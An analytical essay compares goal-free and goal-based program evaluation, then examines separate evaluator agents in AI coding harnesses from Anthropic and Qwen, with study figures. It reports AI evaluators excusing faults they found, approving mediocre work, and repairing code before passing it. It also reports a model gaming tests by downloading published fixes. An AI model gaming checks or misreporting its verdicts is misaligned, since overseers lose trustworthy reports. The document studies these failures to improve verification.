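Critics have long objected that goal-free evaluation lacks fixed procedures. Scriven replied that evaluators can combine it with any method that does not itself require goals, such as interviews, surveys or experiments. Youker has since added checklists and a list of documents to screen. These additions show that people can carry out a goal-free evaluation, but two competent evaluators who follow the same principles may still examine quite different effects.

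The third principle creates a timing problem. In 11 of the 12 cases that Youker compared, the evaluators began during or after the program, without an experimental design. A goal-based evaluator of the homework club can test the children's math before the club opens, because what to measure is clear from the goal. A goal-free evaluator who notices in the sixth month that parents are working more has to ask them how many hours they worked before the club opened. The evaluator then has to rule out other causes, such as a new employer in town.

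A wide search also turns up more coincidences. If an evaluator tests 20 outcomes that the program does not affect, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Most goal-free evaluators rely on interviews and observation instead of statistical tests, but coincidences can mislead them too.

Scriven argued that if a program achieves its goals, the achievements should be visible even to an evaluator who hasn't been told what the goals are, and that they are irrelevant if they aren't. This is too strong. An evaluator who watches the club and talks to parents but never looks at the grades could miss a modest but valuable rise in math grades.

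### Needs instead of goals

The fourth principle asks the evaluator to judge effects as good or bad, which requires a standard. In Scriven's version, the standard comes from the needs of the people the program affects. The evaluator of the homework club would find out what local children and parents need, perhaps a safe place in the afternoon, help with reading and time to play. The parents' longer working hours count in the club's favor if families need the income, and the lost soccer practice counts against it if the children have no other exercise. The evaluator still has to decide how much of each need the club should meet and how to weigh the needs against each other.

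Critics usually object that evaluators will replace the program's goals with their own. The evaluation scholar Jane Davidson replied that only an incompetent evaluator would do this, that evaluators have to use valid and defensible sources of values, and that the preferences of program staff would not be a great substitute. Davidson is right about the staff, but two competent evaluators may still disagree about values, such as whether children need better math or more free time. The town may also have studied this question before it chose the goal, and a screener would hide the town's answer from the evaluators along with the goal.

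Youker has dropped the needs assessment as an unnecessary step, following the political scientist Evert Vedung, who wanted to save the evaluator's time. But the evaluator still has to judge the effects. An injury to a child at the club is clearly bad, even without a needs assessment. To judge a trade-off between homework and soccer without one, the evaluator has to rely on the people interviewed, professional norms or personal taste, which makes it harder to answer the objection about the evaluator's own goals.

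### Two teams at a summer camp

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches is *Who Needs Goals?* (Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016), in which two teams evaluated the same day of training. Thirty graduate students of occupational therapy trained more than 40 staff at a summer camp for people with disabilities, teaching techniques such as feeding and dressing campers and helping them move from place to place.

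The evaluators were 13 graduate students in a social work course on program evaluation. Seven were randomly assigned to a goal-based team and six to a goal-free team. Each team received a handbook and separate lessons on its approach, and every student signed a contract not to discuss the evaluations with the other team. The course instructor kept the program's goals hidden from the goal-free team.

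Youker and colleagues compared the two reports by the same four steps that Scriven's scheme distinguishes:

| Step | Goal-based team | Goal-free team |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Safety; trainer competence; efficient organization; comprehensiveness; knowledge retention and application | Understandable; educational; organized; approachable; flexible; applicable |
| Levels | 13 rubrics covering all five criteria | One rubric, for "applicable" |
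| Measurement | Four site visits, nine interviews, questionnaires and tests | Three site visits, one interview, a focus group of seven, a checklist, questionnaires and tests |
| Verdict | A separate finding for each criterion | A weighted total as well as separate findings |

Both teams looked at how well the trainers had organized the day and how much the staff learned. The goal-free team also considered how flexible and approachable the trainers were. Only the goal-based team made safety a separate criterion. The goal-free team's omission is notable because a badly trained counselor could injure a camper, and the goal-free method is supposed to start from the needs of those served. The goal-free team found criteria without the goals but wrote down levels for only one criterion, so its weighted total looks more precise than it was.

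The readers of the reports were the 30 trainers, who had to use the findings to improve future training. They rated each report on 25 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful", on a scale from −3 to 3. The goal-based report averaged 1.91 and the goal-free report 2.00. A statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.07, which Youker and colleagues call marginally significant. They conclude that readers tended to rate the goal-free report more positively, but the share of ratings at each point of the scale suggests a different interpretation:

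| Rating | Goal-based report | Goal-free report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 10.2% |
| 0 | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| −1 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| −2 | 0.1% | none |
| −3 | 2.6% | none |

The goal-free report received more ratings of 3, but also far more of 0. Overall, 93% of the goal-based report's ratings were positive, compared with 86% for the goal-free report. The test, named after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

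$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{based}}(x) - F_{\text{free}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of a report's ratings that are $x$ or lower. The gap is largest at $x = 0$, where $F$ is about 0.07 for the goal-based report and 0.14 for the goal-free one. The difference behind the p-value of 0.07 therefore favors the goal-based report.

The goal-based report has the lower average because of its 19 ratings of −3. Each reader gave 25 ratings per report, so all 19 could have come from one reader who hated the report or misread the scale. Without them, the goal-based average would be 2.03. The test also treats the roughly 750 ratings per report as independent, although they came from only 30 people. All 30 rated the goal-based report first. So the ratings are not evidence that readers preferred either approach.

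A week later, 26 of the trainers took part in a focus group. Fourteen preferred the goal-based report and nine the goal-free one. Those who preferred the goal-based report said they "knew what to look for" in it. Some of the others liked that the goal-free team had noticed things nobody planned. One trainer was pleased that the report credited the trainers with responding flexibly to an unexpected situation with a gait belt, a strap for steadying a person who is walking or being moved. In the earlier questionnaire, another trainer had complained that the goal-free results seemed to "focus on minor details, not actual goals" because the evaluators did not know what the trainers wanted to emphasize.

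That complaint assumes that the trainers' goals determine which details are minor, which Scriven disputed. It may still be correct, but the trainers were being evaluated, so they were badly placed to judge. Nobody asked the camp staff or the campers which report had picked out what mattered. Some of the preferences also had little to do with goals. In *Who Needs Goals?*, an earlier manuscript on the same study, Zielinski (2014) traces many of them to how readable the reports were and how specific their recommendations were.

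The goal-free team's isolation also had weaknesses. The instructor who screened the team also trained and supervised both teams and spoke with each every week, and could have passed on hints without meaning to. Both teams used an existing questionnaire written by the trainers' own faculty, and its questions probably reflect what the faculty considered important, though the goal-free team looked at the results only after collecting its own data. Before the trainers saw the reports, the researchers edited both to remove errors, ambiguities and differences of style, which may have made the reports harder to tell apart.

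The two teams reached similar conclusions about the quality of the training, and Youker and colleagues take this as validation of both. But the teams shared an instructor, a course and some questionnaires, and might well have shared oversights, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did without any contact. There was also only one report per approach. Random assignment makes it less likely that one team was stronger from the start, but one diligent student could still account for any difference between the reports.

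### Earlier comparisons

Two doctoral dissertations, by Evers in 1980 and Youker in 2011, had already compared how useful people find goal-free and goal-based evaluation reports. According to Youker and colleagues, neither found a significant difference. Evers randomly assigned evaluators to training in one of the two approaches and sent them to real projects. The goal-free evaluators rated their own on-site work lower than the goal-based evaluators rated theirs, but the project directors' ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. The goal-free approach may therefore have been harder on the evaluators than on the people they evaluated.

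Walsh (1980), in *An Empirical, Evaluative Comparison of the Goal-Based and Goal-Free Approaches*, applied both approaches to a short workshop for health care professionals and rated each as an evaluation on eight dimensions, including purpose, evidence and reporting. The goal-based approach met the requirements of the task better because its purpose, evidence and analysis fitted together. The goal-free approach was better at raising issues and suggesting new ways to look at the program, but it took more time and needed a screener.

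This result fits the difference between checking a known standard and discovering an unknown one. A goal-based evaluator can plan every measurement around a fixed purpose, and that consistency scores well on Walsh's dimensions. The goal-free evaluator did better at the earlier work of finding out what might be worth measuring. But the result comes from only one workshop, so it may be due as much to the people involved as to the approaches.

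### Using both approaches

Funders who paid for better math grades reasonably want to know whether grades improved, and a goal-free evaluator may never tell them. Scriven's answer was to use goal-free evaluation to "improve" goal-based evaluation in certain places, "not replace it". Evaluators have largely followed this advice, since 11 of the 12 evaluations in Youker's 2019 comparison supplemented goal-based work.

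Two teams can work side by side, as at the summer camp, or one evaluator can start goal-free and learn the goals later. The second arrangement is cheaper, but the goal-free stage must come first because an evaluator cannot forget the goals after reading them. In an early evaluation of a biology curriculum for teenagers with learning disabilities, House and a colleague interviewed the staff only at the end, then compared the goals with their own observations before drafting the report. At the homework club, the evaluator would learn about the math grades at this stage and could still ask the school for them.

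In 1974 Scriven proposed that goal-free evaluation would prove its value if it sometimes found something significant at a cost that the discovery justified. He later made a much stronger claim, that failing to use it was "strictly comparable to not using statistics". The comparisons so far don't support the stronger claim, and they hardly test the original one, because they mostly measured whether people liked the reports. To test the original claim, researchers would have to count the important effects that only the goal-free team found, check with the people served that these effects were real and mattered, and weigh them against the cost of adding that team.

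## Anthropic's app-building agents: a standard agreed with the builder

In March 2026, Anthropic published a harness in which the evaluator and the builder write much of the standard together, whereas a goal-free evaluator avoids the people who run a program so that they can't shape the standard. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes three agents that turn a request of one to four sentences into a complete app. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator builds the app, and an evaluator tries to use the running app in a browser.

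### Why the builder could not judge its own work

When agents judge work they have just done, they tend to praise it, even when it is obviously mediocre to a person. Rajasekaran noticed this most in visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test, but agents also judged poorly on work that a test could check. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, attributes this to the agent's context, which by the end of a long job is full of the agent's own assumptions and the reasoning that led to the result.

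A separate evaluator was still lenient at first, since it was also a language model, and language models tend to judge model-generated text and designs generously. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same harness, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) offer the analogy that people can tell a meal is bad without being able to cook a better one. This explains why criticizing is easier than building, but not why the critic should be a separate agent, since the cook can taste the meal too. Martin's point about context better explains the separation, because an evaluator that starts with a fresh context has no earlier decisions to defend.

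### Four criteria for web design

Rajasekaran began with web pages. "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so Rajasekaran wrote four criteria to replace it:

- *Design quality*: the colors, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- *Originality*: the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults. Purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI-made pages, fail.
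- *Craft*: spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- *Functionality*: users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Both agents received these criteria. Design quality and originality counted for more because Claude's pages were already competent but bland. To set the levels, Rajasekaran gave the evaluator example designs with detailed scores. A person had therefore supplied the criteria, the weights and, through the examples, a good part of the levels. The evaluator still had to recognize a deliberate choice on a page nobody had seen before.

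In each round, the evaluator navigated the live page, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again in a different style. A run took five to 15 rounds and up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped that page and built a 3D room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

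Part of the improvement in the designs came from giving the builder the criteria. Even in the first round, before any critique, the pages were noticeably better than pages Claude made without them. The wording of the criteria also influenced the designs in ways Rajasekaran hadn't expected. For example, saying that the best designs were "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. Calibration had brought the evaluator closer to Rajasekaran's taste, but it still wasn't a full substitute. Scores generally rose from round to round, yet Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

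### From a specification to a contract

For complete apps, Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about features but to avoid detailed technical decisions, since a mistake there would carry over into everything built on it. The generator then worked in *sprints*, stages that each covered one feature. A specification this general did not settle how to test a feature, so before each sprint the generator and the evaluator negotiated a *sprint contract*:

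1. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works.
2. The evaluator reviews the proposal. According to Prabaker and Wilson, it objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases.
3. The two agents exchange files until they agree.
4. The generator writes the code, and the evaluator tests the running app against the contract.

Besides checking each sprint against the contract, the evaluator graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint failed if any of these scores fell below a fixed threshold.

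The contracts were very detailed. The one for a game maker's level editor had 27 criteria. An evaluator can test whether a rectangle tool fills the area the user drags over, and a failure shows what the generator needs to repair. A criterion like "The editor should work well" would give both agents little guidance. Agreeing on the standard before any code exists also makes it harder for the generator to define success afterwards as whatever it built.

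The drawback is that the evaluator reads the generator's proposed tests before making its own list. If the generator overlooks double bookings when building the bicycle shop's booking page, its proposal will contain no test for them, and the evaluator will have to notice the gap in a list that otherwise looks thorough. The planner's specification offers some protection, because the generator didn't write it and the harness regularly shows it to both agents. But the specification is deliberately general and might omit a detail like double bookings. An easy improvement would be for the evaluator to draft its own tests from the specification before reading the proposal.

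Rajasekaran does not report how often the evaluator added something to a contract. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) reports a five-task trial of the same idea in another harness. The reviewer accepted three of the builder's plans in the first round. For a blog post, it noticed that the builder had left out charts, and the plan's score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 after the revision. For a dashboard, the two agents still disagreed after three rounds, so the system went ahead with the builder's revised plan. The three quick acceptances may mean that the plans were good or that the reviewer was lenient. The rule for deadlocks is more worrying because it lets the builder proceed whenever the reviewer keeps objecting.

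A harness can also leave the generator out of drafting the contract. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), where agents refine mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, the planner writes each sprint's contract alone, the generator carries it out, and the evaluator grades the result. This keeps the generator's oversights out of the contract, but not the planner's. The planner also has to get the details right without the generator's help, which is the risk Rajasekaran wanted to avoid.

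### The game maker

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making 2D retro games, with a level editor, an editor for *sprites* (the small images that move around the screen), behaviors for the characters and objects, and a mode for playing the games. A single agent and the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5, received the same one-sentence request. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The harness's planner had expanded the sentence into 16 features, including sound effects, an AI level designer and a way to share finished games, spread over ten sprints.

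The single agent's app looked fine until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard. In the harness's app, the characters moved and the game was playable.

Along the way, the evaluator had caught faults such as these by testing the criteria in the contracts:

| What the contract required | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with tiles | The tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended |
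| Users can select and delete the points where characters appear | The delete key needed two things to be selected, but a click selected only one |
| Users can reorder animation frames through the app's programming interface | The server took the word "reorder" for a frame number and returned an error |

Prabaker says the code with the server fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The evaluator found the fault by using the whole app.

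Rajasekaran found other faults by playing. A character that jumped onto a platform ended up overlapping it. A level designed by the app's built-in AI had a wall too high to jump over, so Rajasekaran got stuck. Nothing in the app explained that users should create sprites and characters before filling a level. A contract that covers one feature at a time is probably a poor way to catch such problems, because the jump and the level designer can each meet their criteria and still produce a level that nobody can finish.

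The single agent's app had the confusing workflow too, and Rajasekaran attributes it to a gap in the model's sense of how people use products. The evaluator ran on the same model, so it presumably had the same gap. If so, the chance $c$ that the evaluator shares the builder's oversight would be close to 1 for this requirement, however well the harness separated their contexts.

The comparison doesn't show how much isolation contributed. Rajasekaran ran the single agent and the harness once each, and the harness had a planner, sprints, contracts and a much larger budget as well as an evaluator. For $200, he could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best app. To measure the effect of isolation, someone would have to build many apps, each several times from the same specification and contracts, with the generator checking its own work in some runs and a separate evaluator checking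 it in others.

### An evaluator that excused what it found

The evaluator in the game-maker run was much better than the one Rajasekaran had started with. In early runs, Claude would find a real fault, talk itself into thinking the fault was minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Prabaker and Wilson likewise describe early evaluators that found bugs and deferred them instead of demanding a fix.

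An evaluator can find a fault and still reach the wrong verdict by excusing it. Separating the evaluator from the builder did not prevent this. Showing the evaluator the builder's *traces*, the record of its reasoning and actions, may make it worse. Prabaker says the team tried this and preferred a structured handoff, because the builder's reasoning can also pass on its mistaken confidence. This supports withholding that reasoning from the evaluator, but the evidence is only the impression of experienced developers, since Prabaker gave no count of the faults found with and without the traces.

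Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that differed from Rajasekaran's own, and revised its instructions to correct them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed some small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

This procedure makes one person's judgment the final standard. The evaluator's instructions reflect Rajasekaran's objections to the apps that happened to be examined. Prabaker hopes much of this carries over to other projects, since models have recurring weaknesses, but says a different field would need its own idea of quality. Nobody reports testing the corrected evaluator on new apps to see whether it still agreed with a person.

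In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A builder that acts on all of them adds needless code, such as tests for situations that can't occur. Anthropic recommends telling the reviewer to flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. But a reviewer following this advice may not report that the work fails the most important requirement if nobody stated it.

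### The music program

Rajasekaran believed that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Rajasekaran first simplified the harness drastically, but the results were worse and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so the next approach was to remove one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, released during this work, could keep a long build coherent without dividing it into stages, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the app after each complete build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator built apps with fewer features.

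Rajasekaran removed the sprints to simplify the harness, and presumably the sprint contracts with them. This left the planner's specification as the main written standard. The generator had no part in writing it, so the standard became more independent of the builder.

The test of the new harness was a one-sentence request for a digital audio workstation, a program for recording, arranging and mixing music. The run took almost four hours and cost $124.70:

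| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The generator made the second and third builds in response to problems the evaluator found. Including those builds, evaluation and repair cost $53.16, or 43% of the total.

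In both rounds, the evaluator found that the music program lacked important features. In the first, it praised the design but found that users couldn't move sound clips along the timeline, that the instruments had no panels with knobs or drum pads, and that the sound effects had no visual editors. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything from the microphone, and that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging.

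The evaluator noted that the specification explicitly called for the features missing in the first round. It was checking the app against a known standard, as it had when it found the three faults in the game maker. The published examples are therefore better evidence that a separate agent helps check compliance than that it discovers missing requirements. Most of the visible discovery happened when the planner wrote the specification and when Rajasekaran used the apps.

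The evaluator also could not hear, so it could operate the app's controls but couldn't judge whether the music was worth listening to. Rajasekaran used the app's built-in agent to write a melody and a drum track for a short song, and thought the agent's composing needed a lot of work. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened found the app well developed and the music poor. The evaluator needed a way to judge sound, or a person who could listen. Separating it further from the builder would not have helped.

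### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the game maker's features and the harness's other builds were close to that limit, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator could handle many of the same tasks alone, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for those tasks.

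The earlier formula for the value of a separate list gives the same result. With $C$ for the cost of running the evaluator, it becomes

$$V = L\,n\,b\,(1-c) - K\,m - C.$$

A better model lowers $b$, the chance that the builder overlooks a requirement. In the worked example with independent errors, $b$ was 0.2 and the net gain was 0.8 before running costs. If $b$ falls to 0.1, the same evaluator finds half as many omissions, 1.4, but may still invent two requirements, for a net loss of 0.6 before running costs. A more ambitious app has more requirements, and the builder may overlook a larger share of them, so the evaluator can become worthwhile again.

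Anthropic's later advice on separate verification differs by model. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to remove separate verification steps, including those left over from old harnesses. The model checks its own work anyway, and Anthropic says that removing the steps saves money without lowering quality. But *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends separate verifiers with fresh contexts for long runs, because they tend to do better than self-critique. Neither guide gives figures. The two recommendations are compatible if people give Fable 5 longer and harder jobs, as Anthropic encourages them to do. Rajasekaran's rule would then explain both, but it could explain almost any result because it doesn't predict where a model's limit lies.

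It is also unclear what "no loss in quality" covers. For example, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If those evaluations use fixed tests, they would rarely detect that an app works as specified but lacks something its users need.

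### A rubric from the user

In May 2026, Anthropic released *outcomes*, a product version of the separate evaluator without the negotiation (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The user writes a rubric, and a separate grader checks the work against it without seeing the agent's reasoning. The agent then revises until the work passes or the attempts run out. In Anthropic's tests, agents using outcomes had a success rate up to 10 points higher than agents in a standard prompting loop, with the largest difference on the hardest problems. This fits Rajasekaran's rule, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the separate grader, because Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether the agents in the standard loop had the same rubric or as many chances to revise.

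The grader has a separate context from the writer but uses the same model, so it probably has many of the same blind spots. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn in *Outcomes* that the grader approves everything by default, and advise users to write rubrics that force it to produce evidence. In their example, an agent writes a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric requires a charging company's profit or loss, cited from its official annual or quarterly report. The grader rejected a news article in the first round and a press release in the second, although the company had filed that press release with the US securities regulator. The user had discovered the relevant distinction between sources in advance, and the grader only had to apply it.

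In the third round, the writer cited the income statement from the annual report, and the grader passed the brief. The rubric also required each quoted passage to support the claim it was cited for. But the passage quoted for the company's $126.7 million loss was only the heading of the income statement, with the dates and the unit of currency, and did not contain the figure.

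## Qwen's evaluator agent for whole code repositories

Anthropic's outcomes grader needs a rubric from the user, but the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba built an evaluator that writes its own checklist and uses it to judge a complete *repository*, the files that make up a program. Their paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) measures how good this evaluator is by comparing its verdicts with *hidden tests*, which neither the builder nor the evaluator sees.

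The work starts from the premise that tests and rubrics only approximate what a person wants, partly because people often notice what they left out of a request only when they see the result. Tests can also impose unrelated or accidental requirements. In one software project, the whole request was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operation. In another, the tests passed only if a message repeated the original programmer's typo.

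The Qwen Team judges a *verifier*, anything that checks work, by three qualities:

- *Scalability*: it can produce verdicts cheaply in the large numbers that training a model requires.
- *Faithfulness*: its verdicts reflect what the user really wants.
- *Robustness*: its verdicts stay reliable across varied work, including work by a model that has learned to exploit it.

Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Human experts are faithful and robust, but too expensive to judge thousands of programs. AI judges are cheap and consider more than tests do, but a model in training may learn to fool them, as it may with tests. In one experiment, a Qwen model used a suspicious shortcut, such as downloading the published fix, and passed the tests in 29% of its attempts at coding tasks. That share fell below 1% when the developers penalized these shortcuts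 during training.

### From a specification to two scores

The evaluator receives the specification and the finished repository. It then works in four steps:

1. It breaks the specification down into a checklist of requirements that it can verify.
2. It inspects the code, runs it, and writes its own tests.
3. It decides whether each item on the checklist passes.
4. It reports a checklist pass rate and an overall score.

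For a library that manages shop bookings, one item might be that a booking outside opening hours produces an error. If the checklist has $N$ items, the pass rate is

$$S_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\text{number of items that pass}}{N}.$$

A library that passes 18 of 20 checklist items gets 0.9, even if one of the two failures prevents it from starting. The evaluator can give that failure more weight in the overall score, $S_{\text{eval}}$, which is its judgment of the repository as a whole. An overall score of 8 or more means the repository is good enough. The checklist supplies the criteria, but the evaluator has no fixed rule for combining them into the overall score.

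### How to score an evaluator

The Qwen Team took its hidden tests from the benchmark introduced in *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025). In each of the benchmark's 104 tasks, an agent starts with an empty folder and must reproduce a real Python library from one document. The tests come from that library, and a repository's hidden-test score is the share of them it passes. The Qwen Team collected repositories from several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and kept up to four per task.

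Suppose the evaluator scores four versions of the booking library:

| Version | Hidden tests passed | Evaluator's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 7 |
| B | 70% | 9 |
| C | 50% | 6 |
| D | 20% | 6 |

*Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the version the evaluator ranks first also scores highest on the hidden tests. Here the evaluator ranks B above A, so the task counts as a miss. *Regret* is the best version's hidden-test score minus that of the evaluator's choice, here 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. If the evaluator had chosen D, the task would still count as a miss, but the regret would be 0.60.

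*Kendall's tau* measures whether the evaluator puts the versions in the right order. The evaluator gets one point for each pair it orders as the tests do, loses one for each pair it reverses, and gets nothing for a tie. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, reverses A and B, and ties C and D:

$$\tau = \frac{4 - 1}{6} = 0.5.$$

A perfect order gives 1 and a fully reversed one gives −1, while random scores give about 0.

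The Qwen Team selected repositories for each task whose hidden-test scores differed as much as possible. These are easier to rank than several similar attempts by one model, which an evaluator often has to compare in practice.

### Five versions of the instructions

The first evaluator often read the code without running it, and when it did write tests, they were too few or too simple. Plausible code with serious bugs therefore passed. The Qwen Team revised the evaluator's instructions to address this and later failures, using a Qwen-Plus model as the evaluator throughout:

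| Version | Main change | Best-of-N accuracy | Average regret | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the code and write tests | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| 2 | Test the program from end to end | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| 3 | Stay in the role of evaluator | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| 4 | Read only the relevant code | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| 5 | Follow more detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

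Version 2 addressed tests that covered individual functions but not the whole program, so a repository could score well even if its parts did not load together. Version 4 addressed unnecessary reading by the evaluator, which read large amounts of code when it needed only the main entry points and the descriptions of how to call each function. This left it less attention for the code that mattered.

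From version 1 to version 4, tau rose by 0.094. If there were no ties, this would mean that the evaluator ordered 74% of the pairs correctly, up from 69%. Average regret did not improve, because version 4 picked the best repository more often but lost more when it picked wrong, about 0.27 on average, up from 0.20. The new instructions would therefore not have helped someone who used the evaluator only to choose one repository per task.

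Some of the gain in accuracy may also be luck, because the developers chose version 4 for its performance on these same tasks. In a later comparison of models, what seems to be the same Qwen model with the version 4 instructions was 62.6% accurate, slightly below version 2's result, as one would expect if luck had contributed to the first result. Its tau was 0.493, so the improvement in ordering persisted.

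Changing the model helped more reliably. With the version 4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an accuracy of 70.4% and a tau of 0.579. Its average regret was 0.052, compared with 0.080 for the Qwen model.

Even a good model may write weak tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 programs, asked for complete test suites, and ran the suites on copies of the programs with one planted fault each. Claude Opus 5 did best, and 96% of its tests were valid, but they caught only 55.5% of the faults. One program had to accept several files at once, and its faulty copy ignored the second. A suite by GPT-5.6 Sol missed this because it tried only one file. Qwen's evaluator has the advantage of seeing the code it tests, so it can look for likely faults. But a repository that passes all the evaluator's tests may still have many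 faults.

### Role confusion

Version 3 was supposed to stop what the Qwen Team calls *role confusion*, in which the evaluator sometimes repaired the builder's code before judging it. For example, if a booking library lost every cancellation, the evaluator might fix the bug and then pass the library, though the user would receive the unfixed version.

At other times the evaluator ran the tests it found in the repository instead of writing its own. Like copying the builder's list of requirements, this pushes $c$, the chance that the evaluator shares an oversight with the builder, toward 1. This can happen even if the evaluator never sees the builder's reasoning or summary, because the repository itself contains part of the builder's standard.

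The evaluator also excused failures, as Rajasekaran's did. When a test failed, it might argue that the builder's different behavior was acceptable. This is the hardest of these habits to correct, because sometimes the argument is right. If the specification doesn't say whether a canceled booking should disappear or stay on the calendar in gray, a test that accepts only one of these is wrong. An evaluator that writes its own tests has to be able to overrule them, but it can also use that freedom to excuse bad code.

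The instructions against role confusion had mixed results. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 62.4%, a difference of only one or two tasks, while tau rose from 0.420 to 0.440 and average regret fell slightly. Most of the overall gain came from the other revisions, not from separating the evaluator from the builder. The effect of any one revision is also hard to isolate, because each version built on the last and the Qwen Team does not print this evaluator's instructions.

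Accuracy and tau may miss part of the benefit, though. Repairing code and excusing faults raise scores, but if they raise every score equally, the order stays the same. The number of high scores is more informative here. Version 2 gave 70 repositories a score of at least 8, and version 3 only 46. The number scoring at least 9 fell from 28 to 13. Some evaluations produced no usable report, which could explain a little of the drop, but the evaluator probably became stricter. The repositories that still scored at least 8 passed 62% of the hidden tests on average, up only slightly from 60%.

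Developers can also prevent some role confusion by restricting what the evaluator can do. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes Gandalf, an evaluator that runs code in the builder's environment but has no tools that can change the builder's work. It therefore can't repair the work even if it ignores its instructions. Developers could also remove the builder's tests before the evaluation. But restrictions like these don't stop the evaluator from making excuses, and Gandalf reads the builder's final message, which may well suggest some.

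### When more instructions make an evaluator worse

Version 5 added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules. Accuracy fell by almost eight points, regret rose, and the overall score matched the hidden tests less closely. The Qwen Team concludes that moderately detailed rules help a weaker evaluator, but too many rules overwhelm it.

Research on other tasks makes this plausible. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, when writing code, kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Newer models can presumably handle more rules, but an evaluator that inspects a repository must also keep track of much more than a style guide.

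The evidence from version 5 is weaker. Tau fell only from 0.473 to 0.471, and much of the drop in accuracy could be chance, since version 4 lost almost five points when the developers apparently ran it again. It is fairly clear that the extra rules did not help, but less clear that they did harm. The Qwen Team could have checked whether the evaluator's limited capacity was the cause by giving the version 5 instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, but it reports the comparison of models only for version 4.

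The kind of detail may matter as well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which small judges needed more precise criteria than large ones. This is compatible with Qwen's result, despite the apparent conflict, because a precise criterion describes good work and so leaves the evaluator less to decide, while a list of forbidden commands gives it more to remember without describing good work.

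### The checklist against the overall score

The Qwen Team used the overall score to measure accuracy, regret and tau because, it says, this score correlates better with the hidden tests than the checklist pass rate does, and consistently so. Its own results contradict this for three of the five versions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall exactly together:

| Version | Overall score and hidden tests | Checklist pass rate and hidden tests |
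|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.541 | 0.516 |

These are Pearson correlations, which the Qwen Team calculated within each task and then averaged. Rank correlations show the same reversal. With the version 4 instructions, the overall score did better for all four models the team compared, but by less than 0.05.

Which version of the instructions looks best depends on which of the two scores is used. The checklist score in version 2 has the highest correlation in the table, but the checklist's correlation fell with every later revision. If the developers had chosen a version by its checklist score, they would have stopped before addressing role confusion. They chose version 4 because of how well its overall score performed, so that score's good result there is unsurprising.

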